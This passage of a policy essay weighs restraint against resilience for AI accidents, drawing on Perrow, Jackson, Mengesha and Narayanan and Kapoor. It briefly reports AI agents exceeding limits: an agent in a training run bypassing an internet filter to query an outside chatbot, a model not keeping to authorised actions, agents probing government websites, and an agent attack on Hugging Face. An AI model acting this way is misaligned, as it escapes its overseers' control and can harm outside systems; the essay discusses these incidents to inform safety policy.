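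Six days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model that it rated "Critical" for hacking ability, but it gave only a small group of testers full access to those abilities. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run. The company also said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to OpenAI's agents having probed US government websites during the summer.

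OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By 28 September it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

A company under heavy commercial pressure can therefore stop some of its work for weeks and give up a planned product. The September pause was close to what Perrow would have advised, because tools connect a model to other systems. But each pause followed an incident or a worrying test, and the work in August did not prevent the escape in September. OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause would end.

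On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each laboratory, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

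Evaluators may find dangers, but only the other two steps would directly slow anyone down. A company can't take those steps alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes provisions for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These provisions cover how companies manage their systems, but not how fast they develop them or what they connect them to.

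AI companies do not know how much caution is enough, and this uncertainty makes such agreements harder. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When the players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would make it harder for a company to decide after an incident that its case was an exception. The proposal is untested, and companies have reason to resist it because it would reduce their freedom in responding.

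### Preparing to recover

Resilience is the ability to withstand an accident and recover from it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of RAND starts from Perrow's theory and tells countries to expect "inevitable normal AI accidents". He compares these accidents to fires. Some will start whatever people do, so a country needs firebreaks to stop them from spreading.

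Jackson's suggestions are mostly ordinary forms of slack. A person who lets an agent manage their money should keep a separate account that the agent cannot reach, so they can still pay their bills if the agent empties the main one. A power company should be able to return to manual operation. A data centre should be able to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else. Jackson acknowledges that fallbacks can be inefficient and that keeping them ready costs money.

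Jackson also argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage. In his example, a country that gets advanced AI later but has 5 per cent lower accident costs can eventually overtake the country that got it first. The result depends heavily on how large those costs are, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and the first country has a five-year head start.

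| Leader's yearly accident costs | Leader's yearly gain | Follower's yearly gain | Time for the follower to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | About 2 years |
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 900 years |

The commercial argument for resilience is thus strong only if accidents consume most of the benefits. Otherwise, a company that cares only about winning may still prefer to be first. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the more favourable scenarios.

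Companies may also invest too little in preparing for accidents. Mengesha points out that the company that prepares pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. Jackson notes that a careful company can still be harmed through its connection to a less careful one. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. The Future Society found that the capacity to respond to AI incidents often exists "on paper only".

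Jackson's calculation adds up benefits and costs for a whole country, and he openly leaves out who receives them. Perrow would have objected because a country can gain overall while the people who suffer the accidents get little of the benefit and have no say in the decision.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience, but they use "normal" in a different sense from Perrow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread gradually and remain under human control, as electricity and the internet did. Perrow called accidents "normal" because the structure of a system produces them. Both senses can apply to the same technology. Electricity spread over decades, and power grids still have blackouts in which small faults combine.

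Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety concerns slow the use of AI where mistakes are costly. Slow adoption would give institutions time to adapt, which is a form of slack. They mention a hospital program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that regulators can write new rules as new dangers appear, citing the circuit breakers that followed the flash crash.

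They expect risks to come mainly from the use of AI, not its development. The attack on Hugging Face is a serious counterexample, because it came from a test inside a laboratory and most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented it.

### When recovery is impossible

The flash crash was easy to learn from because the markets soon recovered and regulators could write new rules. Resilience depends on somebody surviving an accident with enough resources to repair the damage, and having time to apply the lesson before the next one.

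An accident that ended civilisation would leave nobody to respond to it. If the chance of such an accident were 1 per cent a year, the chance over fifty years would be about 40 per cent. Halving the harm from every other accident would not change that figure. Only prevention, including restraint, can lower the yearly chance, and cutting it to 0.1 per cent would reduce the fifty-year chance to about 5 per cent.

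Supporters of resilience largely agree that prevention is still needed. Jackson sets human extinction aside and says his paper is not an argument against prevention. Mengesha writes that prevention still matters most for existential risk, and that institutions cannot rely on learning by doing when accidents become more severe and leave less time to respond.

The two approaches overlap, because a firebreak can stop a recoverable accident from growing into an unrecoverable one. A pause can also give people time to build firebreaks. But nobody knows whether AI could cause an unrecoverable accident, or how likely one is, and restraint has drawbacks if the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This is a good reason to judge each system by its own catastrophic potential.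 Backups and refunds are probably enough for an agent that sells theatre tickets, but they could not undo the harm if an agent helped somebody release a deadly new virus.

Restraint has to come before the accident, when public pressure for it is weakest. Mengesha reports that many researchers expect governments to accept costly measures only after a harmful incident or a near miss. If the accident would be unrecoverable, only a near miss would help. OpenAI's pauses suggest that such warnings can change what a company does if somebody recognises them in time.
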